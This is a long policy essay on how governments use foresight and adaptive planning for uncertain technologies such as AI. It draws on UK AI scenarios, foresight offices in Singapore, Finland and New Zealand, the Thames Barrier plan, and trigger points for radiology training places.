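Lawfare gives an example of what planners lose without probabilities. In September 2019 the US Naval War College ran a game about a respiratory epidemic in cities. It produced lessons about decision-making but no usable probabilities, and the coronavirus pandemic began a few months later. A forecaster would probably have put the chance of a pandemic that winter very low, but even a 2 per cent annual chance would have justified buying more masks.

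In 2023, the British office noted that forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. The experts it consulted put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. Any probability that reflected this disagreement would have to be a wide range, but it would still be more useful to a finance ministry than no probability at all.

### Which ministries have used the scenarios?

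The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the scenarios and regularly ask for them. Its report lists 13 departments and other government bodies that contributed to workshops for the new edition, including the Treasury and the ministries for health, transport, education and defence. But those ministries' plans, such as the teacher training targets for 2026/27 and the Defence Investment Plan, show little sign of the scenarios. This is partly because officials had largely finished both documents before the new edition came out, but the first edition had been public for over a year.

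Officials also write their own scenarios. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a foresight team in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, sketched three separate futures for government analysts. Scenarios written for one profession may well suit it better, but they show how easily officials can end up working from local versions instead of a shared baseline.

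The Department of Health and Social Care is the only named department whose use of the scenarios the office documents. It adapted Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for a study of AI in health and care, extending each further into the future. Officials examined the effects on patients, staff and equality, and revised the scenarios using interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI specialists. This careful work shows that a ministry can turn general scenarios into specific ones, but the office does not name any policy that changed as a result.

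The department also assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier. The assumption is defensible as a forecast of capability, but leaving out those scenarios weakens the stress test. In 2026 the same department has been working on an NHS workforce plan that reportedly relies on technology to hold down staff numbers. Such a plan is most likely to fail if AI saves less work than ministers expect, and AI saves the least work in the two scenarios the department left out.

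## Foresight offices and legal duties to look ahead

British ministries can use the official AI scenarios or ignore them. Three smaller countries have gone further and assigned responsibility for looking ahead. Singapore gave it to an office close to the prime minister, Finland gave it to a committee of parliament, and until this year New Zealand gave it to the head of every government department. All three have produced a great deal of foresight work, but it is hard to find a hospital, road or school plan that changed because of it.

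### Singapore's office near the prime minister

Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s and opened a scenario office in 1991, which moved to the prime minister's office in 1995. SARS killed 33 people in the country in 2003, and in 2004 the government started a horizon-scanning programme within its national security secretariat. In 2010 it added the Centre for Strategic Futures, a think tank inside the public service. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a set of eight country profiles, traces this history and credits much of it to one very senior official who promoted foresight in every post he held.

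*Institutionalizing Foresight*, a policy brief for the United Nations (Maharjan, 2026), cites the centre as an example of how a small team with good contacts can have a large effect. According to the brief, successful units typically have 6 to 15 professionals.

In Singapore, an early sign of change can reach senior officials in fairly few steps. If an analyst in the scanning programme notices that hospitals abroad have begun to let software clear normal X-rays without a doctor, the centre can work through the consequences with the health ministry. Senior officials from across government can also discuss them in a network set up under the head of the civil service. Since 2010, a unit in the finance ministry has been responsible for building such work into budgets. Officials also have a reason to take part, because skill in foresight helps them win promotion.

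The School of International Futures gave Singapore 5 out of 5 for impact, but its profile includes no sectoral plan that changed. It's therefore unclear whether the health ministry in this example would have trained fewer radiologists.

The coronavirus pandemic was a fair test of a system shaped by SARS. In March 2020 a charity for migrant workers warned publicly that the virus could spread through their crowded dormitories. Within weeks it did, and dormitory residents made up more than nine in ten of Singapore's recorded infections that year. Either the government's scanners missed a danger that a charity could see, or they flagged it and ministers failed to act in time. Singapore did well in other respects, with only 29 recorded deaths in 2020, and its preparations since SARS probably helped. But the government demanded more space per resident in new dormitories only after the outbreak.

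### Finland's report and the committee that answers it

Finland turned to foresight during a deep recession in the early 1990s. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and later made it permanent. Once in each four-year term, the government submits a report on the future, and the 17-member committee prepares parliament's reply. Ministries also write their own futures reviews to inform the next government's programme. They can draw on Sitra, a publicly owned think tank that has its own money and answers to parliament, and on a national network of companies, universities and regional councils.

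In Finland, a ministry or Sitra notices a signal, the government puts it in the report, the committee responds, and the parties may take it up when they negotiate a coalition after an election. This is slower than Singapore's route, but it is public and includes opposition politicians, so a warning has a better chance of surviving a change of government.

Climate policy is the best example of influence. In October 2009 the Finnish government used its report on the future to set a goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2015 parliament put the same figure into a climate act that also requires the government to write plans for meeting it. The report may have contributed to this, but European Union leaders also endorsed a cut of 80 to 95 per cent in October 2009, so Finland might well have adopted the target without the report.

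A similar effect is harder to find for technology. The government's report of 2017 and 2018 was about how work was changing, including through automation. That may have prepared politicians for the subject, but a health ministry can't work out from a report on work in general how many nurses to train.

### New Zealand's duty on every department

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 required the chief executive of each government department to publish a long-term insights briefing at least every three years. The McGuinness Institute (2021), a think tank in Wellington, calls the briefings the country's first foresight instrument since the Commission for the Future in the 1970s. Departments received no extra money for the work. They chose their own subjects, worked independently of ministers, and consulted the public twice, first on the subject and then on a draft.

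A department sent its finished briefing to a minister, who had to present it to parliament, where a committee examined it. After that, nobody had to act on the briefing, and ministers did not have to reply to it. The law barred departments from saying which policy they preferred. These rules protected officials from quarrels with their ministers but made the briefings easy to ignore.

*An Experiment in Governmental Futures Thinking* (Menzies, Jackson and Boston, 2024) assessed all 19 briefings from the first round. Fourteen used at least one foresight method, but only four developed scenarios. Most avoided politically sensitive subjects, though the Treasury raised the option of a capital gains tax. The reviewers concluded that the briefings had had "minimal impact" on public debate or policy, even though all three had advised on the scheme's design and so had more reason to praise it than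 to find fault. They acknowledged that it was too early to judge long-term effects.

The transport ministry's August 2022 briefing about automated vehicles on New Zealand's roads shows how a warning could be neglected. The ministry had studied the subject in more detail than most American regions had. When a parliamentary committee examined the briefing, opposition members complained of "an ideological view around car use". Parliament listed the committees' reports on the briefings for debate in mid-2023 but did not debate them before that year's election.

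For its next briefing, the ministry used its national travel model to simulate a day's travel in 2055. It chose its scenarios after noting how much population growth and new technology had changed transport over the previous 30 years. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Long-term Insights Briefing 2025* (2025), a summary of the consultation, only ten people and organisations responded to the draft, and all found it too narrow. One observed that the ministry had raised the population by 25 per cent and found that travel times changed in proportion.

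### How often the briefings discussed AI

In 2025 the McGuinness Institute asked NotebookLM, an AI tool from Google, which departments had discussed AI in the first round. The institute's *Supporting screenshots for LTIBs to support Think Piece 43* (2025) lists six: the Public Service Commission, Internal Affairs, Conservation, Stats NZ, Primary Industries and Health. Internal Affairs oversees the government's digital services, and Stats NZ works with data. Excluding their briefings and the business ministry's one on blockchain, four of the remaining 16 discussed AI.

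This figure is probably too low. The institute labelled the tool's answers as unverified, and some look wrong. According to one answer, the word "poverty" did not appear in the main text of any briefing, which would be surprising in about 1,200 pages that cover prisons, young people at risk of unemployment and the wellbeing of Pacific communities. The transport ministry was also missing from the tool's count, even though automated vehicles appeared in its summary of the briefings' AI content. Adding transport raises the share to 5 in 16.

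Menzies and colleagues read the briefings and looked for drivers of change, the forces each department expected to shape its subject. Digital technology was a driver in only three of the 19 briefings, while population change was a driver in 14 and climate change in eight. Departments could therefore mention AI without treating it as a force that would change their field.

The titles give a rough idea of whether this changed in the second round, which began to appear in August 2025. The Public Service Commission's *Published briefings* (2026) lists both rounds up to 2 March 2026:

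| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings listed | 19 | 12 |
| Titles that refer to technology or the digital age | 4 | 3 |
| Titles that name AI | 0 | 0 |

Departments chose nearly all the first-round subjects before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the second-round subjects afterwards, yet the share of titles about technology rose only from 21 to 25 per cent. Some of these departments may discuss AI at length in their briefings, especially Corrections and Defence, which both chose new technology as their subject. The official list is also incomplete. In July 2026 the McGuinness Institute's *OIA 2026/14* (2026) pointed out that Inland Revenue's new briefing, on tax, was missing.

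Australia tried a different arrangement, in which a central team works with several departments on a small number of briefings. The first briefing, in late 2023, covered how AI might affect trust in public services. This is only one case, but it suggests that a central team can pick a subject that matters to every department but that none would choose for itself.

The New Zealand briefings are not sectoral plans, so even a serious discussion of AI in them matters only if planners used it in their staffing or building plans.

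### From 34 briefings to one

In 2025 Judith Collins, the minister for the public service, proposed to end the duty on departments. According to the Public Service Commission's *Amendments to Public Service Act 2020* (2025), departments had told her that the law was too prescriptive and that their briefings overlapped. She wanted long-term thinking to be part of everyday advice instead of a separate task every three years. Menzies and colleagues had also found duplication and wanted fewer briefings. They reported that many officials who had worked on the first round would not willingly do so again.

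But Collins's critics thought one briefing was too few. The Governance and Administration Committee's *Public Service Amendment Bill* (2025) records Labour's warning that departments would probably stop writing briefings if they were free to. The Clerk of the House, parliament's senior official, argued that separate briefings helped members and the public engage with long-term trends. The Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower public spending, proposed in its *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* that, as a compromise, departments write joint briefings for each sector. That would probably have been the best way to save money without losing the departments' expertise.

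The government itself did little analysis of the decision. The Public Service Commission's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) classed the change as exempt from a full assessment because it affected only internal administration, and reported mixed views among departments. *Unlocking Government documents with AI* (McGuinness and McGuinness, 2025) reports that Brian Roche, the country's most senior public servant, was saying at the time that the public service was not as future-orientated as it should be.

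Since 3 June 2026, the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) has required only the head of the prime minister's department to produce a briefing, at least once in each three-year period from 1 June 2026. The first may appear as late as May 2029. The head of the prime minister's department must also issue guidance on long-term thinking to the other departments, whose chief executives remain responsible for advice on the long-term effects of policies.

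### What reviews of foresight offices found

Researchers who study these offices agree on most points. Maharjan writes that most foresight units remain isolated from main government decisions. The brief recommends a small core team with permanent funding, a senior sponsor, a contact in each ministry, and a head of planning who turns scenarios into spending choices. The School of International Futures also found that senior support mattered. In Canada, for example, it traced much of the central unit's influence to a steering committee of senior officials and to the office that serves the cabinet.

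The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy, reached similar conclusions in 2022. After interviews and workshops with Finnish officials, it reported that Finland did plenty of foresight work but connected it only weakly to decisions. This usefully corrects the School of International Futures, which had given Finland 5 out of 5 for impact a year earlier.

These studies share a weakness in relying heavily on interviews with people who run foresight units, or on examples those people supply. They know best how their offices work, but their jobs depend on others believing the work is useful. The researchers often have an interest too. The School of International Futures sells foresight training and advice, and the British office that commissioned its study runs foresight projects. The OECD helped to train officials in Lithuania, Italy and Malta, then published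 the lessons itself.

Maharjan's brief draws its advice from what it calls "successful practice in governments worldwide". But researchers who look only at successful units can't tell whether failed ones also had 6 to 15 staff and a senior sponsor. Health Canada, the federal health department, opened a foresight unit in 2006 and closed it in 2009, while Canada's central unit has lasted through several governments. A unit inside a health ministry is closer to the staffing plan but may be easier to cut.

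Canada's central unit measures its influence partly by asking its steering committee and users how much they value its work, and by counting requests. This shows whether officials like its work. A better study would start from the sectoral plans. Researchers could take every health, transport and education plan from the past ten years in a few countries, apply the deletion test to each technology, and ask the planners where any change had come from. They could then compare ministries with and without a foresight unit, but would have to allow for the possibility that forward-looking ministries are more likely to set one up.

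### Weak signals and standards of evidence

Even a well-placed office has to persuade officials who apply a different standard of evidence. Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of change, such as a single hospital using a new kind of software. Planners and finance officials want established findings. The modellers who calculate England's teacher training targets, for example, include a new policy only once ministers have fully developed it. By the time a signal meets such a standard, it may be too late to act if the response has a long lead time.

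The standards exist for good reasons. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years. British hospitals still had far too few radiologists in 2021, and following his advice would have made the shortage worse.

Strict standards also protect officials from sales claims. When New Zealand's Public Service Commission asked for ideas for its second briefing, Microsoft wrote that AI would be a defining feature of the century and could add $76 billion to the economy (Public Service Commission, *LTIB topic consultation 2024 email submissions*, 2024). Officials had good reason to distrust the figure, because Microsoft sells AI and had helped to produce the estimate, but this was no reason to doubt that the subject mattered. The commission eventually chose integrity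 in the public service as its topic.

Planners who wait for experts to agree can miss things too. Menzies and colleagues judged which subjects the New Zealand briefings had neglected by using the World Economic Forum's ten leading risks for 2023 and the main themes of an Australian Treasury report, neither of which included AI. A year later, the Forum's survey ranked harm from AI sixth among the risks of the next decade.

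The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a ministry doesn't need the same evidence for every response. Suppose that scanners tell the invented health ministry that software may soon read most scans alone, and let *p* be the chance that they are right. For £1 million the ministry can record how many scans each radiologist handles, which would let it change course early and save £50 million if the signal proves true. This is worth doing if

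*p* × £50 million > £1 million

or whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. Suppose it could instead cancel its extra training places at once. That would save £100 million if the scanners are right and cost patients the equivalent of £150 million if they are wrong. It is worth doing only if

*p* × £100 million > (1 − *p*) × £150 million

or when *p* is above 60 per cent. A weak signal can therefore justify measurements and trials long before it can justify a change in training places. In Hinton's case, the ministry would have started counting scans in 2016 and carried on training radiologists.

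Even cheap responses add up. If scanners sent the ministry 50 signals a year and it spent £1 million on each, at least one would have to prove true for the ministry to break even. Scanners therefore have to be selective, and they should record how likely they think each signal is to prove true, then check the results a few years later. An office with such a record could show a sceptical finance ministry how often its warnings came true, and would learn whether it was raising too many false alarms.

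### Getting foresight into the budget

The most common criticism of foresight offices is that they have no power over budgets, so a ministry can praise a foresight report without changing its spending request. Maharjan points out that scenarios cover decades, while governments work with annual budgets and elections every few years.

Governments have tried several ways of building foresight into planning. Singapore put foresight staff inside its finance ministry. The US Coast Guard does an intensive horizon scan every four years and gives the results to its incoming head, who then issues a strategic plan. New Zealand's defence planners committed to testing their assumptions about the future in each new round of investment planning. Britain's 2004 study on flooding is a well-known example of foresight work that helped to raise spending.

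The Netherlands has the clearest link between foresight work and a sectoral plan. According to the School of International Futures, a 2018 public health foresight study was the basis for the government's national health policy. The study also provided the baseline for a national agreement on preventing illness. But the researchers built that baseline, called the Trend Scenario, by extending past trends and assuming that policy would not change. It reached the plan partly because it resembled the forecasts planners already use, and for the same reason it was unlikely to include a technology that breaks with the past.

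Putting foresight work inside a finance ministry doesn't solve this problem either. New Zealand's Treasury must look at least 40 years ahead when it reports on the public finances, and it combined one of these reports with its first insights briefing. The combined report covered the ageing population, economic shocks, a major earthquake and climate change. The Auditor-General still asked the Treasury to consider a wider and more integrated range of scenarios.

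A more promising remedy would be to require planners to respond to foresight warnings. Finland's parliament has to answer the government's report, but no health or transport ministry has to say what it will do differently. A finance ministry could require each department to list the foresight office's main warnings in its next spending request and say, for each one, whether it had changed its plans, started a cheap trial or decided to wait. A department that decided to wait would have to give its reasons while there was still time to question them.

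## Flood plans with built-in decision points

In 2007 the British Treasury raised a budget and cited a foresight study as a reason, which foresight offices hope for but rarely see. The Office of Science and Technology had published the study, *Future Flooding*, in April 2004. For it, David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had asked 60 experts how the risks of flooding and coastal erosion might change over the next hundred years, and what to do about them.

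### Four futures for British floods

The experts started from the flood damage at the time, which was about £1.4 billion in an average year. The country spent another £800 million a year on managing floods. They then wrote four scenarios, which differed in whether people put private consumption or the community first and whether power lay with national or international institutions. They gave each scenario its own level of greenhouse gas emissions and calculated the damage in the 2080s if flood policy and spending stayed the same.

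| Scenario | Values | Emissions | Yearly damage in the 2080s with policy unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Markets | Consumerist | High | Rises by around £27bn |
| National Enterprise | Consumerist | Medium-high | Highest as a share of GDP |
| Global Sustainability | Community | Low | Rises modestly, but falls as a share of GDP |
| Local Stewardship | Community | Medium-low | Rises by less than £1bn and falls as a share of GDP |

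Flood damage rose in all four scenarios, so ministers could see that the existing budget was too small without knowing which scenario was most likely. The hypothetical health ministry could not draw a similar conclusion from its AI scenarios, because some called for more radiologists and others for fewer. The experts slightly overstated their case when they wrote that existing policies were "not an option". In the two community scenarios the economy grew faster than the damage, so a sceptical Treasury official could have argued for waiting.

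They also gave ministers estimates of what flood protection would cost and achieve. In the worst case, a mixture of engineering, flood storage, land-use planning and better warnings would cut yearly damage from river and coastal flooding from £20 billion to about £2 billion. The engineering would cost between £22 billion and £75 billion by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. In the Global Sustainability scenario, relying on engineering alone would cost £52 billion, compared with £22 billion for the engineering in a mixed approach.

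The best evidence that the study influenced policy is in the Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011). It quotes the Treasury's 2007 spending review, which cited the study's warning about climate change and announced that flood spending would rise "in line with this" from £600 million in 2007/08 to £800 million in 2010/11. The department for local government also credited the study with shaping its rules on building in floodplains.

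Two of the review's four authors had helped to lead the original study, so they had an interest in finding that it had an effect. Severe floods had also hit England in the summer of 2007, a few months before the spending review, and would probably have led the Treasury to spend more even without the study. One respondent told the reviewers that officials quoted the study mainly for "authority", and that the government had ignored its advice on funding when it later cut spending.

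### A plan for the Thames without fixed dates

In 2004 the experts thought that around 2030 the country would have to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London that protects the city from storm tides. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, later concluded that it could last until 2070. A plan that fixed its replacement for 2030 would have been decades too early. The agency's 2012 plan, Thames Estuary 2100, instead sets the order of the works and lets the dates change.

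According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, river walls upstream of the barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency closes the barrier's gates when it expects water to come over the walls. The agency will have to close the gates more often as the sea rises. Higher walls would let it leave the gates open on more days, giving engineers time to maintain them.

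There are seven options for the barrier itself. Four have similar balances of costs and benefits:

- upgrade the present barrier
- upgrade it later and first create four marshland areas to store flood water
- build a new barrier at Long Reach, further down the river
- build one at Gravesend Reach, further still

The other three options include a second set of gates, and locks for ships. They cost too much to justify at present, but the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whichever option it chooses first, so its first choice must allow for adding the gates and locks later. For example, engineers could add the extra gates to a new barrier at Long Reach, but the present barrier would need further improvements before they could convert it. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, which is part of the cost of keeping them open.

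Under *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including ones for sea level, people, property, wildlife habitat and the condition of the defences. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. If sea-level projections change, the agency moves the deadlines but keeps the required wall heights the same, so a landowner knows how high to build even if the year is uncertain.

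Works must be complete before the estuary reaches set thresholds. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) lists two of them. One is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, the most that allows for proper maintenance. The other is a water level at Southend, near the river's mouth, of 5.24 metres above the national reference point in a flood with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in any year.

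The number of closures depends on how managers use the barrier as well as on water levels. Carbon Brief reported that by 18 February in the winter of 2013/14 the agency had closed the gates 43 times, 38 of them for river floods and only five for tidal floods. The agency intends to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, which would lower the count even if the sea did not change. The threshold has also changed. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, an early paper on the Thames, used 70 closures a year. Anyone who copies the method should therefore record environmental changes separately from managers' decisions.

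### What the ten-year review changed

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results of the first full review:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning those walls | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Raise the walls upstream | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
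| Have that option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Options still open | Two favourites | All |

New climate projections led to the earlier date for the upstream walls. The barrier decision moved because the agency now allowed more time for planning and approval, although it still expected to need the new defence by 2070. An adaptive plan can therefore go wrong if planners forecast sea levels correctly but underestimate how long their own government takes to act.

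### Adaptation pathways and the Dutch delta

Dutch researchers turned this style of planning into a general method. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues start with possible measures and ask under what conditions each would stop meeting its goal, which they call its adaptation tipping point. For example, a dike might be good enough until the sea has risen 50 centimetres. Planners use scenarios only after finding this point, to estimate when the sea could reach that level, perhaps 2060 if it rises fast and 2100 if slowly.

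Next they draw a map like that of an underground railway, in which each line is a measure and each station is a point where planners can switch to another. A route across the map is called an adaptation pathway. Planners choose first steps that leave several good routes open, and decide what to monitor to know when to switch. They ask how long a measure will remain good enough, whereas analysts using a fixed set of scenarios, like the transport department's, ask how well a scheme performs in each future. People who disagree about the speed of sea-level rise can often still agree on the map. The method suits problems in which one or two measurable quantities cause most of the damage, because few people could read a map that covered ten.

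The Dutch government takes a similar approach in its Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and fresh water for the whole country. In 2008 a state commission advised raising the level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, by up to 1.5 metres, so that it could store more fresh water and still drain into a higher sea. That would have meant rebuilding dikes and harbours around the lake. In 2014 the government chose instead to add pumps to the dam between the lake and the sea, and to keep the lake's average winter level unchanged until at least 2050. It left a much smaller rise as an option for later. Officials reconsider the programme's main decisions every six years.

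### The rule for decision dates

A plan of this kind works only if the decision comes early enough:

latest safe decision date = expected threshold date − lead time

For the Thames, the 2012 plan implied a lead time of 20 years (2050 to 2070), and the 2023 plan implies 30 (2040 to 2070). The history of the existing barrier supports the longer figure. A catastrophic flood in 1953 created the pressure for a barrier. Construction began 21 years later, in 1974, and the gates came into operation in 1982, 29 years after the flood.

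In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a Financial Times report that threatens the 2040 date. Senior agency officials had told ministers that London may need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, because the agency is using the gates more than it expected. Building one could take up to 30 years. The rule then gives these dates:

| When London needs the new barrier | Latest safe decision |
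|---|---|
| 2070 (published plan) | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2020 |

If the earliest date is right, the deadline passed three years before the agency updated its plan. If ministers wait until 2040 to decide, a new barrier could be finished in 2070, ten to twenty years late. The same report projected 50 closures a year by 2035, which would bring the existing barrier to its maintenance limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency has said publicly only that it is assessing its options, and it has not changed the published dates. If a signal arrives after the latest safe date, it is too late for the planned response, and planners have to find a faster one.

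They can also shorten the lead time by doing some of the work before they commit to building. Suppose that designing a barrier, getting legal consent and acquiring land take ten of the 30 years. If the agency did this work early, it could wait until 2035, rather than 2025, to decide how to meet a threshold expected in 2055. It might never recover the money, but the early work would cost far less than a barrier.

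Planners can also turn the date into a measurement:

trigger point = limit − (yearly change × lead time)

Take an invented barrier that can cope with 40 centimetres of further sea-level rise from 2026 and would take 30 years to replace.

| Yearly rise | Sea reaches the limit | Latest safe decision | Rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 2126 | 2096 | 28 cm |
| 8 mm | 2076 | 2046 | 16 cm |
| 16 mm | 2051 | 2021 | Already too late |

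The slowest rate is close to the 4.26 millimetres a year that a gauge at Silvertown in east London recorded from 1990 to 2018, according to The Insurer's *River Thames shows “clear influences of climate change”*. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a projected rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, and the middle rate would roughly reach the top of that range.

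A trigger point of 28 centimetres is right if the sea rises slowly, but at the middle rate the sea would reach it in 2061, leaving 15 years for work that takes 30. A trigger point of 16 centimetres is safe at both rates, but if the sea rises slowly, the government would have to decide in 2066, three decades earlier than necessary. Planners therefore need to watch the rate of change as well as the level, and accept that with a safe trigger point they will sometimes build too soon.

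### A trigger point for training places

The invented health ministry could use the same rule for its plan to double radiology training from 40 places a year to 80. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose the extra places stop being worthwhile once software reads 30 per cent of the country's scans without a doctor. Specialist training takes five years, and the ministry needs another year to collect figures and change the intake, so the lead time is six years. If the software's share grows by 3 percentage points a year, the trigger point is 30 − (3 × 6) = 12 per cent.

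| Part of the plan | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of scan-reading that software does alone, weighted by the time a radiologist would have needed |
| Trigger point | 12% |
| Response | The next intake returns to 40, and trainees in their first two years may transfer to another specialty |
| Check in the other direction | If the share is still below 3% in 2032, the ministry keeps the 80 places and removes any savings from software from its staffing forecast |

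The weighting matters because software will probably handle the easiest scans first, and those take radiologists the least time. The last row protects patients if the ministry keeps expecting software within a year and it doesn't arrive. The Health Foundation has called for review points in NHS workforce planning, and with a table like this, reviewers would know what to do at each one.

Under this rule, the indicator cannot help with decisions whose lead times are too long. Medical school places have a lead time of at least twelve years, so the same growth in the software's share would put the trigger point at 30 − (3 × 12), which is below zero. The ministry could not get enough warning from any measurement of this kind, so it would have to set the intake on other grounds and use the trigger only to divide young doctors among specialties.

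### Where the comparison with the sea breaks down

The sea gives planners plenty of notice. The gauge at Tilbury, east of London, has a record going back to 1911, and shows an average rise of 2.68 millimetres a year up to 2018. The rise has accelerated in recent decades, but next year's sea level will still be very close to this year's. Software could spread through hospitals in a different pattern, and the trigger point depends heavily on which one:

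| How the software's share grows | Share six years before it reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| By 3 percentage points a year | 12% |
| It doubles every two years | About 4% |
| It doubles every year | About 0.5% |

In the last case, the ministry would have to cut its intake when software was doing 0.5% of the work, perhaps in a handful of trial hospitals. Many technologies never get past that stage, so a ministry that acted every time would repeatedly cut places unnecessarily. If it waited for stronger evidence, it would act too late.

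Measuring AI's capabilities instead of its use would give warning earlier but less reliably. At the pace METR recorded up to February 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about 24 times in six years. Nobody can work out from this how many radiologists will be needed. The Environment Agency also depends on projections, but oceanographers broadly agree on how warming raises the sea, whereas AI forecasters disagree about both the process and its speed.

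The software's share could also jump, from almost nothing to a tenth or more within a year or two, if regulators allowed it to report normal chest X-rays without a doctor. Unlike the tide, this change needs the government's permission, so ministers could announce it several years ahead, or introduce it one type of scan at a time, and adjust training places on the same timetable. But patients would then wait longer for a cheaper and perhaps better service.

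Mistakes in training are also smaller and easier to limit. Each year that the ministry acts too late, it trains 40 more people than it needs. If London gets its barrier too late, one storm could flood a large part of the city. A trigger point that gives two years' notice instead of six is almost useless for a barrier, but it is still worth having for radiologists because it can prevent unneeded training in later years.

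### The price of admitting that a plan may change

A minister who publishes an adaptive plan is easy to criticise. If she promises 80 training places unless software reaches 12 per cent, the doctors' union can call it a delayed cut, and the Treasury can ask why it should fund places that she may abolish. Good applicants may choose a specialty with a more certain future. The Thames plan creates similar uncertainty for landowners at Long Reach and Gravesend Reach, who may not learn until 2040 whether the agency wants their land for a barrier.

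A published trigger point gives the minister some protection in return. When she cuts the places, she can point to a condition that has been public for years. But she could also move the trigger point when it became inconvenient, so it would be better if somebody else reported the measurement.

The Dutch have gone furthest in protecting such a plan from politics. Since 2012 a law has required an independent-minded official, the delta commissioner, to propose the programme each year, and the government to send it to parliament with the budget. A separate Delta Fund, initially worth about €1 billion a year, pays for the work, and unspent money stays in the fund. Under an ordinary annual budget, a ministry that postpones a project risks losing the money, so it has a reason to build before it has to. The fund largely removes that reason, which an adaptive plan needs because much of its value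 comes from waiting. Flood defence also became an easy cause to support in both the Netherlands and England after the storm of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and about 300 in England, whereas no comparable disaster has built public support for planning the number of radiologists.

Britain has secured long-term funding for only part of its plan. The Institution of Civil Engineers' page *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)* describes a £450 million programme that has been under way on the estuary's defences since 2015. A new barrier has no such funding. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the agency's published estimate for all the work up to 2100 is £16.2 billion, 50 per cent more than in 2012. Officials now think the barrier alone could cost at least £20 billion, up from earlier estimates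 of £6 billion to £9 billion, and the agency is still looking for ways to pay. If ministers chose a new barrier in 2030, they would have to start finding that money for a project that might open around 2060, at least six general elections later.

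## Which explanations fit the cases

The officials who planned London's flood defences did not know how fast the sea would rise, but they allowed for that uncertainty in the plan's deadlines and land rights. Most planners in health, transport and education did nothing similar for AI or self-driving vehicles. The six explanations for such omissions differ on which plans will leave a technology out, so the cases can be evidence for or against each. A ministry can wait for a bad reason and still avoid harm by luck, so the cause of an omission doesn't show whether it did harm.

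### Mandate boundaries

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that government agencies avoid tasks far from their main mission and are wary of joint ventures, because both threaten their independence. In Britain, for example, a transport official can easily regard AI as the business of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published the government's AI action plan in January 2025. If Wilson is right, ministries will include in their plans the technologies they buy or develop themselves and leave out the rest.

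Defence fits this prediction well. Armed forces test and buy their own weapons, and both the US Marines and the Royal Navy changed major purchases because of new technology. New Zealand's briefings fit too, since departments with a digital role or subject were more likely to discuss AI, but there were only three of them.

The explanation that planners leave out technology because another body is responsible for it doesn't fit NHS England. In February 2023 it absorbed NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, so it was plainly responsible for the technology. That June it published a workforce plan in which AI changed no identifiable figure. Missouri's transport department owns the highways that self-driving vehicles will use, but it still left those vehicles out of its traffic forecasts.

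Boundaries inside an organisation seem to matter more than boundaries between ministries, because reorganising ministries would not have prevented any of the following cases. At 15 of the 17 American regional organisations that researchers interviewed, planners did not clearly treat new technology as part of their normal work. England's curriculum panel added AI to computing but did not change the balance of other subjects. The Department for Education's modellers cut the target for computing trainees while their colleagues were adding AI to computing lessons.

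### How budget offices treat AI

Ministries also take some of their assumptions from other agencies. They rarely forecast the whole economy themselves, so if a budget office left AI out of its growth figures, every plan that used those figures would leave it out too.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress forecasts independent of the president's. In its February 2026 outlook, CBO (2026) expected productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopted generative AI. *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*, from the Washington think tank AEI, puts the boost at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. By 2036 the economy would be 1 per cent larger than without AI, according to *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026). The administration expected growth of 3 per cent a year and CBO expected 1.8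 per cent. Over ten years that difference would change the size of the economy by about 12 per cent, so the 1 per cent from AI is a small part of CBO's forecast.

Even this small allowance drew criticism. American labour productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, attributes the acceleration to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. According to 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his article, an error of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth would change federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also think the acceleration probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. But CBO was forecasting the next ten years, and its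 forecast could be right even if AI has contributed nothing to productivity growth since 2022.

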